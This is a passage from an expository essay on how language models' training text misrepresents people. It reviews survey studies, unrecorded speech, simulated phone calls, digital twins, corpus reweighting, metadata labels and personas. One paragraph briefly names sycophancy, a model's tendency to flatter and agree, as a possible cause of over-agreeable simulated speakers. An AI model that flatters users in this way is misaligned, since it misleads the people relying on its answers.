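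Newer post-trained models also gave answers that varied too little, with ratios of 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.60 for Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o predicted no variation within any country on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, although Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). A model that applies the same answer to every respondent misrepresents public opinion, even though a developer may have good reasons to train an assistant to reject such violence.

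These results show that a bias against non-WEIRD countries can appear during post-training, but the corpus may also contribute. If a base model has learned little about how Nigerians differ from one another, tuning that favours a single best answer may push it towards the same stereotype for all of them. Ziaei considers thin coverage in the training text a plausible cause but did not measure it. The gap was nearly absent in another model family, Qwen 3.5, so tuning does not always produce it.

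The ratios also do not test Atari and colleagues' finding, because they measure how much a model's answers vary, not which country's answers they resemble. A base model's answers could vary as much for Nigerians as for Americans, and its average answers could still be closer to those of Americans in both cases.

### Tracing a result to the corpus

To attribute a survey result to selection in the corpus, researchers would need to change only the corpus. They could train two base models the same way, but include far more text by Kenyans in one corpus, and then ask both models the same questions in varied order. If the extra text moved the answers towards those Kenyans give, and not just towards an even spread, that would be good evidence that the corpus matters. The researchers could then give both models the same post-training to see how much of the difference remains in the finished assistants.

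Researchers running such an experiment would still need to choose carefully whose writing to add. Pages by Kenyan journalists might move the model towards the opinions of educated people in Nairobi and away from those of the country's farmers. Comparing the model's answers with separate survey results for the two groups would show whether this had happened.

None of these survey studies meets that standard. Atari and colleagues call the training data the "most likely" cause but do not test it, and Zhou and colleagues compare models that differ in much more than their corpora. Ziaei's comparison is the best controlled, but it holds the corpus fixed and so measures the effect of tuning. Comparing Levine and colleagues' historical model talkie with its modern twin would come closer, since the two differ mainly in their training text. Giving both the same survey could show how much a model's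 answers depend on the period its training text comes from, though not how much they depend on the country.

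## Speech, private conduct and unwritten skill

Surveys record what people tell a pollster, but most of what people say and do never reaches a pollster, a publisher or a web page. A corpus can miss it for four reasons:

- Nobody transcribes most speech.
- People hide some of what they do.
- Some conduct is so routine that nobody thinks to describe it.
- People have skills that they cannot put into words.

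No single remedy covers all four. Audio recording would capture a conversation at breakfast, but a surgeon could be recorded talking all day without explaining how she knows that a stitch is tight enough.

### How much goes unwritten

Researchers estimate how many words people speak daily by giving volunteers a recorder that switches on briefly throughout the day, then transcribing the clips. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, pooled 631,030 such recordings from 2,197 people in four countries. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349, and individuals ranged from under 100 to over 120,000.

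By comparison, Penedo and colleagues' web corpus has about 2,900 words of German per native speaker. If German speakers talk as much as these volunteers, that is less than a quarter of what each one says in a day. The corpus leaves out most books and private messages.

People may also speak and write about different things. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* analysed recordings of 542 Americans and found little moral language, so a model that learned about conversation from opinion columns would overestimate how common it is. Transcripts like these rarely become training text. Tidwell and colleagues, who ran the study, published their word counts but withheld the recordings and transcripts to protect participants' privacy.

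Conduct that people hide is the hardest to measure, because researchers who ask about it rely on people's willingness to disclose it. *Grandchild contact and grandparents’ positive and negative emotions in daily life* gives a rough idea of how much can go missing. The study used the same kind of recorder, but participants could delete private clips, the research team removed others, and nobody transcribed the other speaker's words. Only 63 per cent of the grandparents' three-hour periods had usable recordings. Some of the gaps may have been silence, so the figure does not measure how much people hid.

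Routine conduct is easier to check because phones log it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared logs of digital media use with people's own estimates. Across 44 studies the correlation was only 0.38. In 49 comparisons of averages, the estimated average was within 5 per cent of the logged one three times, too high 23 times and too low 23 times. People have trouble recalling things they do often and in the middle of other activities.

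Other comparisons also disagree about the direction of the error. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported 146 minutes of social media a day, while the logs showed 102. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* found no significant difference among 495 adolescents who estimated their use right after three weeks of logging. But individual errors can cancel out in an average, as when one person uses her phone for an hour and reports three, and another uses hers for three hours and reports one. Logs can also be wrong, for instance by counting apps that run in the background.

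The selection formula assumed that every account in the corpus is accurate. These studies suggest that even if everyone kept an honest diary, a model trained on the diaries would learn what people believe they do, which often differs from their actual behavior.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering along curves whose sharpness depends on her lean and the square of her speed. Physicists can write this rule down, but very few cyclists know it, and reading it would not keep a beginner upright.

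Experts can evidently describe some of what they leave out when someone asks. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a finding that medical experts omit about 70 per cent of the critical decisions when they describe a procedure to novices. Teaching based on systematic interviews with surgical experts described 22 per cent more steps on average.

A corpus also demonstrates some tacit skills very well. Few English speakers can explain why "a big red bus" sounds better than "a red big bus", but they follow the rule when they write, so a language model can learn it from their sentences. A corpus captures much less of skills such as cycling or surgery, which do not produce text.

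### Telephone calls written by models

Switchboard is a collection of about 2,500 American telephone calls between strangers who were paired and given a topic. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, asked four language models to write similar calls. The two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, are open models tuned on chats and role-play. The researchers matched the topics and the speakers' age, gender and education, then compared about 200 calls from each model with 200 real ones.

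Some instructions also asked for words such as "oh" and "uh-huh". In this table, a higher similarity score means each turn was closer in meaning to the one before it.

| Who produced the call | Asked to use "uh-huh" | Words per turn | "Uh-huh" per 100 words | Similarity of early turns | Long excerpts judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 14 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | No | 53 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 35% |
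| GPT-4 | Yes | 56 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 84 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 78 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 24% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 17 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Wayfarer | Yes | 19 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 16% |

In conversations written by GPT-4 and Claude, turns were roughly four to six times as long as people's, and the speakers agreed far too much. When Mayor and colleagues did not specifically ask for conversational words, GPT-4 began 24 per cent of turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5 per cent. When they did, Claude began 77 per cent of turns with "oh". People often say "uh-huh" alone to show they are listening, but the models tended to use it to start a long turn. "Okay" appeared in 83 per cent of real closings and almost never in the models'.

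The Vicuna and Wayfarer calls were closest to real calls in length and similarity, but judges were least likely to believe that people had produced them. These measures therefore leave out much of what makes a conversation sound human. But the judges' verdicts are weak evidence, because each row covers only four or five calls. The 64 per cent for real calls could also be due to chance, and other judges who saw short openings of real calls attributed them to bots 71 per cent of the time.

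Mayor and colleagues suggest that models have learned from a great deal of fictional dialogue, which contains little of the feedback and repair (clearing up misunderstandings) found in speech. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in on a conversation* (2024) reports that a model was much worse than people at finding the points in a transcript where another speaker could come in. The researchers blamed the lack of transcribed talk in training data.

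More transcripts may not solve this. Mayor and colleagues cite models tuned on conversation that still could not predict these points. A transcript usually leaves out tone and timing, which help a listener tell when a speaker is about to stop.

Models also have trouble imitating written chat, which has no sound to leave out. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) generated 100,000 simulated conversations, pairing each with a real one between a person and a chatbot. The simulated human messages matched the real ones rather poorly in style and content, to a similar degree in English, Chinese and Russian. They matched better when the person wrote somewhat like a model.

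### Predicting clicks and purchases

Online shops and video platforms log what people do, so researchers can test a model's predictions against actions instead of accounts of them. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 people. Models had to predict a shopper's next action, and whether the shopper would buy anything, from the session so far. Models fine-tuned on such sessions predicted both significantly more accurately than models that were only prompted.

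A log records what a shopper did but not why, so the researchers had a model invent reasons for the actions in the training data. *OPeRA* (2025) instead combined the actions in 692 sessions with the shoppers' own explanations. These may be better than invented ones, but they are still self-reports and can have the usual errors.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, followed 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou for three months. They gave each model a user's profile and history, then asked it to predict what the user would do next with a video, advertisement, live broadcast or product. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 44.55 overall. Giving models more than about 32,000 tokens of history did not necessarily help.

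The models predicted more actions than people took. Suppose a user likes 5 of 100 videos, and a model predicts 20 likes, of which 4 are correct. It has found 80 per cent of the real likes, but only 20 per cent of its predictions are correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, is 32 per cent. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested scored below 40 per cent on actions such as liking and sharing.

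Reporting bias could explain some of this, since people rarely write that they saw a video and scrolled past. The models also portrayed users as too polite and too similar, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to post-training. Their test can't separate these causes. The log is also an incomplete record of behaviour, because Chen and colleagues removed hate speech and other harmful interactions and chose the users closest to the centre of each behavioural group.

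Even a user's own explanation of an action may leave out some of what led to it. Chen and colleagues used a model to help trace 180 purchases and similar actions back through a platform's logs, then checked the results by hand. In 82 per cent of cases, the steps spanned several parts of the platform, such as search and live video. Over 60 per cent of the decisions relied on something from more than three days earlier. A buyer who says "I needed a new phone" may have forgotten the video that first interested her.

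### Effects of post-training

A model can behave unlike people even if its corpus describes them well. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, people decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. A model scores well if it assigns high probability to the responses people made, including their mistakes.

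Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers may remove human biases that the base model had captured.

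Each pair of models shares the same original corpus, so text missing from that corpus cannot explain the difference between them. Some of the excessive agreement in the telephone calls may also have a cause other than the lack of recorded speech. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which instruction-tuned models simulating users were too predictable and cooperative. Mayor and colleagues also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, as a possible cause.

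*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that tuning on human preferences could make responses less human-like. People may prefer answers they would not write themselves. Tuning on people's actual responses brought the length and variety of the models' output closer to human levels in all four evaluations. Prompts that asked for a natural answer or described an ordinary forum user had smaller or less consistent effects.

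Researchers could test how much of the problem comes from the corpus by giving a base model the first half of a newly recorded call and letting it write the rest. Mayor and colleagues tested only tuned models. If the base model's speakers also talked in long, tidy paragraphs, the lack of recorded speech would be a more likely explanation.

### Centaur and transcribed choices

Experiments can record choices that people would never think to write down. In 2025, Binz and others introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that they tuned on Psych-101, a collection of experiments with about 60,000 participants. Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on tasks in the later Psych-201 collection that it had not trained on. Its fit to people's responses improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), so tuning can also make a model more human-like.

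The researchers who built Centaur also presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism behind it, and that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that matching people's behaviour does not show that a model shares their mental processes.

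These objections matter less for predicting people's choices than for understanding how they think. For prediction, a more serious concern is Centaur's difficulty with small wording changes that alter a question's meaning. Improvement on new experiments is also weaker evidence about behavior outside experiments, because a participant who knows that a psychologist is recording her choices may behave differently from someone alone with her phone.

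### Interviews and digital twins

Some researchers try to fill the gap one person at a time. Joon Sung Park and others (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts, so that it could answer new questions as each of those people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports how well these simulations did on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey:

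| What the model knew about each person | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 0.74 |
| The interview | 0.83 |
| The interview and survey answers | 0.86 |

Normalized accuracy allows for people's inconsistency by dividing the model's success rate by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. The model scored 0.09 higher with the interview than with demographic details alone. The simulations scored 0.80 on a personality test but only 0.66 on economic games. Scores on such different tests are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people's choices are harder to predict than their stated opinions.

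A digital twin is a simulation that answers as one particular person, and researchers can build one from a questionnaire instead of an interview. The Twin-2K-500 dataset (2025) contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, thinking, economic preferences and other characteristics. Twins built from it gave the person's own answer about 72 per cent of the time. Dividing that figure by the rate at which people repeated their own answers gives a normalized accuracy of 0.88, so people repeated their answers about 82 per cent of the time.

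Twins can be highly accurate without capturing what makes each person different. Suppose everyone rates holidays highly and parking fines badly. A model that gives the average rating for each will match nearly everyone's pattern of answers, but it won't show who likes holidays most. To test whether the twins capture such differences, researchers take one question at a time and check whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers.

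*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used this stricter test. The correlation was 0.145 for simulations with a short persona, 0.080 for those with no personal information and 0.001 for random answers. The full twins did significantly better, but their correlation was modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Predicting which customers will buy a product requires this kind of accuracy, which can be low even when the match rate across questions is high.

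Binz and colleagues found even less benefit from personal details. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available, changed a model's fit by −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. These details were much less detailed than a two-hour interview, and the models had to predict individual responses in experiments, many of which may have little to do with a person's background.

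Interviews and questionnaires also depend on what people choose to disclose. A man who hides his gambling from his wife may also hide it from an interviewer, and a digital twin built from that interview could accurately reproduce his false answer.

### Whether novels and forums fill the gaps

Some private life does get into text indirectly. Novelists describe affairs and family quarrels, diarists record what they would not tell their friends, and people on anonymous forums admit to things they hide at home. Court transcripts also preserve some ordinary speech. A model trained on all of these could learn a good deal about conduct that no single source describes fully, just as it can learn that people normally have two legs from a complaint that both legs hurt.

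The improvement in Qwen's base models supports this view somewhat, because these models had no special training to simulate participants. But the newer models may have learned from more psychology papers as well as more novels, and Binz and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two. Their experiments also provide little evidence about the conduct people hide.

These indirect sources are all subject to selection too. Mayor and colleagues point out that fictional dialogue includes little of the detail of real conversation, much as captions leave out where a cup is standing. Diaries cover only the people who keep them, and a novelist can guess wrongly about what her neighbours do in private.

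Even truthful forum posts can misrepresent how often things happen, because people are more likely to write about a robbery than a quiet evening. A model could learn from a forum how couples' quarrels about money start and what people say in them. But if couples who divorce are more likely to write about their quarrels than couples who make up, the model will overstate the chance that a quarrel leads to divorce. Court records could supply the number of divorces, but correcting the estimate would also require the number of quarrels that couples settle at home, which nobody counts.

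## Changing what the predictor is trained on

A developer who knows that a corpus misrepresents the world can give some of its documents more weight, label them by source, or collect new ones. To test whether this helps, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text, and most of the survey studies did not do this. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so nearly all the controlled experiments use models far smaller than current ones.

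### Removing text and measuring the effect

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They varied the date of the corpus, the filter, and the mix of sources one at a time. They then fine-tuned the models on the same tasks, so differences in the scores should come from the corpus.

To measure the effect of a corpus's age, researchers trained models on versions of C4 built from pages crawled up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, Twitter and science tasks from various years. Each year of mismatch between corpus and test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after the models were tuned on examples from the same year as the test. Scores fell faster when the test was newer than the corpus, but the 2022 models also did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years.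 The mismatch barely affected the scores of a much smaller model with 20 million parameters.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the dates of the training text affect what models predict. It inferred the year each model treats as the present from the verb tenses the model predicts after phrases such as "In 2019 there". Across 13 models, the inferred year differed from the end of the training text by 0.85 years on average. In OLMo 2, it shifted between two stages of training that used different mixes of text.

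Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that Google had used for PaLM, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the worst-scoring 9 per cent of C4 raised the average score on question-answering tests by 2.5 per cent. Scores on biomedical and academic questions rose most, by about 6 per cent, although the filter rates such writing poorly. Scores on questions about books fell, although the filter favours books. Auditing whose pages a filter removes is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do worse.

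Filtering out toxic text, such as insults and threats, made the models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognizing it. Removing the most toxic 39 per cent of C4 lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7 per cent.

To test sources, Longpre and colleagues removed them one at a time from the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources:

| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Change in average score | Change on the most closely related questions |
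|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −6.2% (web) |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2% | −5.8% (biomedical) |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% (academic) |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | +1.0% (books) |
| OpenWebText | 7% | −1.4% | −4.1% (web) |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | −1.3% (Wikipedia) |

Common Crawl mattered more for academic questions than the academic papers did, and removing it lowered scores on those questions by 5.9 per cent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web is broad enough to include much of the relevant academic material. Part of the loss may have come from shrinking the corpus, though removing code, 19 per cent of the corpus, barely changed the average. The smaller differences may be noise, since removing Wikipedia raised one group of scores by 7.2 per cent for no obvious reason.

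Other experiments add or remove training documents about particular facts. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them hindered it, but models sometimes failed to learn a fact despite the extra documents or learned it despite the removal. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses removal to study whether facts learned in one language carry over to another. It continues training an English model on Persian text with certain facts taken out, then tests the model on those facts in Persian, so a correct answer probably comes from the English text. The same design could show whether a model's Telugu advice about renting a flat comes from English pages or from pages translated into Telugu.

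Experiments on culture are harder to find. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) tuned models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese texts with different linguistic features, then tested the models' cultural knowledge. The sets of text were equal in size, so the amount of text cannot explain differences in the scores. But the experiment changed only the tuning text, so it does not show what would happen if the original corpus contained more Arabic. None of these experiments measured the effect of adding text in a neglected dialect, such as African American English.

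### Giving some documents more weight

Importance weighting makes each document count more or less in training, so that the corpus matches a chosen population. The weight for a group is

w = (the group's share of the population) / (the group's share of the corpus).

If each document is given a weight w, training lowers the sum of w · (−log p) over the documents, where p is the probability that the model gives to a document. A developer can get much the same effect by showing the model documents with larger weights more often.

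Suppose half of a country's people live in cities and half in villages, but city people write most of the web pages (invented figures):

| | Cities | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Pages in the corpus | 900 | 100 |
| Weight of each page | 0.56 | 5 |
| Writers who keep hens | 10% | 70% |

A perfect predictor of these pages would learn that 16 per cent of people keep hens if the pages are unweighted, and 40 per cent if they are weighted. The second figure is correct if the people who write pages are typical of their neighbours.

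The correction makes the estimate less stable, because it depends heavily on the villagers' 100 pages. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted pages that would give about the same precision. Here it is 360, for a corpus of 1,000 pages. If villagers had written only 10 pages, each would need a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would fall to 40. A single villager who bought hens would then raise the national estimate by 5 percentage points. A language model might also memorize those 10 pages, including the writers' names and spelling mistakes, instead of learning what villagers have in common.

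If villagers wrote nothing, no weight would help. The formula would divide by zero, and the predictor would learn the city figure of 10 per cent.

Weighting by group also does not correct the bias within each group. If villagers write web pages mostly to advertise farm holidays, the figure of 70 per cent is too high, and giving their pages more weight increases the effect of that error on the national estimate. Correcting this bias would require a separate weight for each outcome, based on reporting rates that are usually unknown.

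Developers already reweight their corpora, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, but to raise benchmark scores and not to match a population.

### Dividing training time between languages

In multilingual training, developers often use a simpler method called temperature sampling. If language i makes up a share p_i of the corpus, the training procedure draws text in that language with probability

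q_i = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α.

The exponent α is 1 divided by the "temperature". When α is 1, each language keeps its original share, and when α is 0, every language gets the same share.

For example, Penedo and colleagues' web corpus has 262 billion words of German and 0.9 billion of Telugu. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion words from just these two languages:

| α | Telugu's share of training | Times the model sees each Telugu word |
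|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 17 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 |

Repeating the Telugu pages a few times may help, since a model rarely learns everything from a text the first time. But the seventeenth pass adds no new information about Telugu, and it rewards the model for memorizing the exact wording. It also uses training time that could have gone to new German text. If some pages labelled as Telugu are in another language, the model trains on those seventeen times too.

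Temperature sampling also keeps the proportions within each language. If pages about boats in some language mention marinas four times as often as fishing nets, repeating all those pages leaves that ratio unchanged. The method can therefore help with thin coverage, but it doesn't reduce reporting bias.

### Labels for source and date

Metadata conditioning keeps a page's address or date, which most developers discard, as a label:

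1. The developer puts a label before each document, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" or "year: 2014".
2. The model learns to predict the document given the label. The training procedure usually does not score it on predicting the label itself.
3. The developer leaves the label off some of the text, so that the model also learns to work without one.
4. A user sets the label to the source or date she wants, or leaves it out.

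A model trained without labels learns a blend of its sources,

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c),

where p(c) is the share of text from source c. Suppose a passengers' forum describes trains as late 80 per cent of the time and a rail company's log does so 10 per cent of the time. If the forum supplies nine tenths of the text, the blend is 73 per cent. A model trained with labels can give 80 per cent for the forum and 10 per cent for the log, so the forum's volume no longer affects the answer for the log.

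In an early example, *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on text labelled by source, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews and individual Reddit forums. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the label for horror fiction and praise for a kitchen tool under the label for reviews. Given "My neighbor is", it wrote a complaint about "a jerk" under the label for a relationship forum and a description of a neighbour threatening to sue under the label for a legal forum. People seldom post on either forum about neighbours who cause no trouble, and the labels could not remove this shared reporting bias.

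Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, labelled news articles by year. The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019, so a model trained on undated news from both years may give neither answer a high probability. The researchers took a million articles from each year, trained models on those from 2010 to 2018, and tested them on facts that change over time. They scored the answers out of 100 by how closely they overlapped with the correct ones.

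| Model | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The date labels helped slightly in both periods, and one labelled model did at least as well as nine separate ones. The later facts were not entirely new to the models, which all started from a version of Google's T5 whose training text ran to April 2019. Taking the same number of articles from each year also reweighted the data, since the web has more recent news than old. But the models with and without date labels were trained on the same articles, so comparing them measures only the effect of the labels.

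Later projects separate periods more strictly. *TiMoE* (2025) combines several models and switches off those trained on text from after the question's date. It scored about 3 per cent higher on time-sensitive questions than other models of similar size, though most of those had different training text. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of twelve models trained from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Asking all twelve the same question could show how changes in the written record affect the answer.

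### When labels help and when they hurt

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and used plain text for the rest. After 160 billion tokens, the model trained this way averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained only on plain text, which needed 240 billion tokens to match it. A model trained with the domain labels throughout scored only 50.3 when the test prompts had no label. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains with several model sizes and corpora.

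Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together, whatever the source is called. The name does matter when a user sets the label. On one test of common sense, the model trained with labels scored 54.7 per cent when given no label, 60.9 per cent when given a trivia site's address, and 53.6 per cent when given 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts.

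Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software. They found a gain, however, when they used full URLs and mixed the unlabelled text in throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, their model performed as well as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only on prompts that included five worked examples. Without examples, it did hardly better than the ordinary model. Broad quality and topic labels did not speed up training, but users could steer the output with the topic label.

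*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed quality scores and topic labels raised the average test score from 46.7 to 47.3 per cent, while coarse ones made no difference. Using web addresses and detailed quality scores together gave no lasting advantage over using either alone.

The experiments on artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* may explain why the length of the prompt matters. Each text followed one of 32 sets of rules, chosen by five hidden settings, and labels revealed some or all of those settings during training. The researchers then gave the models the start of a text without labels and measured how often they completed it grammatically:

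| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Labels for three settings | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

A model trained on labelled text can often get the answer from the label, so it has less practice at inferring it from the text. It could therefore give a worse answer to a short question that has no label. But an ordinary question contains more clues than five artificial symbols, and in Fan and colleagues' tests on real text, address labels did not lower the average score, even on short prompts.

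*MAPLE* tested whether labels help a model keep countries apart. A model asked when the school year starts may say September, which is right for the United States and wrong for Australia. The researchers trained models on English-language news with and without labels for address, country and continent. They gave both sets of models the country with each question and measured how often the preferred answer changed correctly between two countries. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0 to 7.8 per cent for models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4 to 24.1 per cent for models with 3 billion, so model size had a much larger effect than labels.

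The researchers also left one continent at a time out of the training text. The models became worse at predicting news from the missing continent, with or without location labels, so the labels did little to make up for the missing text.

### What each change can correct

The rail company's log and the passengers' forum show how the three remedies differ. Giving the log more weight moves the blended estimate towards the log's figure. Labels let a user ask for either source without changing its weight. Both remedies rely on existing records, so if the company had kept no log, someone would have to collect new text, for instance by paying passengers to write down every journey, including uneventful ones. Kamath and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to mention positions and absences in captions. Collecting new text can also introduce a new selection effect, because passengers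 who agree to keep a diary may travel at different times from those who refuse.

None of these experiments on weights, labels or filters tested whether a model's probabilities moved closer to real-world frequencies. They used benchmarks, held-out text, or facts with a definite answer. A model could do better on all of these and still put the probability of a robbery on a given evening at five in six. *MAPLE* reports an accuracy gain of 8.4 points on Durmus and colleagues' opinion questions, but a model can be scored as correct for choosing a country's most common answer even if it greatly overestimates how many people there chose it.

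The most direct evidence comes from Plečko and colleagues, who further trained finished models on a few thousand stories about a representative sample of Americans. The models moved only slightly closer to population figures, but such training is a much weaker change than correcting the whole corpus from the start.

A better test would train several models from scratch on versions of one corpus: the original, a reweighted version, a labelled version, and one with new accounts of ordinary days. Researchers could then ask each model how common various events are and compare the answers with survey results. The survey would have to cover events that were not used to set the weights. Otherwise, a model could score well by reproducing the frequencies built into the corpus, and the test would not show whether it had learned anything about other events.

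## Aiming a trained predictor at a chosen population

A researcher can try to make a trained model answer as a chosen population would, without changing the corpus. She can describe a person in the prompt, tune the model on survey results, or correct its answers statistically afterwards.

Researchers use the term "persona" for a description in the prompt of who is answering, such as "You are a farmer", placed before a question. Source labels added in training record where a text came from, but the word "farmer" in a prompt only points to documents that mention farmers. People who don't farm write many of these documents, and the farmers who write the others mention their job mainly when it is relevant.

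Suppose 60 per cent of farmers support a plan to protect wolves. Novelists, journalists and campaigners wrote 80 per cent of the texts in which a farmer gives an opinion on wolves, and 20 per cent of the farmers in those texts support the plan. Farmers wrote the rest, often after losing sheep, and 50 per cent of these farmers support the plan. A perfect predictor of these texts would put farmers' support at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 per cent. A farmer who writes fondly about wolves without mentioning her job doesn't affect that figure.

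### Insiders, outsiders and variety

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether personas sound like insiders. Their studies, reported in *Large language models that replace human participants*, included 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity. The researchers used six measures to check whether a model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the imitators'. The table shows in how many comparisons the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators'.

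| Persona | What life is like in America | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border when it was prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. Wang and colleagues suggest that people outside a demographic group write much of the text that names it. White people, for instance, seldom mention their own race. This remains a hypothesis because the study compared answers and did not examine the training text. The models may also have answered as if blindness was relevant to the question, since a person who opens a comment by saying she is blind usually has a reason to.

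Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model. Names made less difference for White personas. Either explanation could account for the improvement, because a name suggests who is speaking without making race the subject. This method doesn't work for traits that names don't suggest, such as blindness.

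The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to use only three points of a five-point scale. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, turned the answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the training objective, which rewards likely text. I think post-training is the more probable cause, because all four models had been tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, and such tuning removed much of the variation in Ziaei's comparison.

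*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a tuned model that chose answer A in all 200 of its separate replies but, when asked for the whole distribution, correctly gave 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. Asking for percentages therefore avoids one cause of overly uniform answers, provided the model has learned the right percentages.

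### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues made the best-known case for personas in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which introduced the term "silicon sampling" for replacing survey participants with simulated ones. They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, with details such as age, race, ideology and party. They then had GPT-3, a base model, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and did the same for two other elections.

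| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Votes matched, everyone | Votes matched, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

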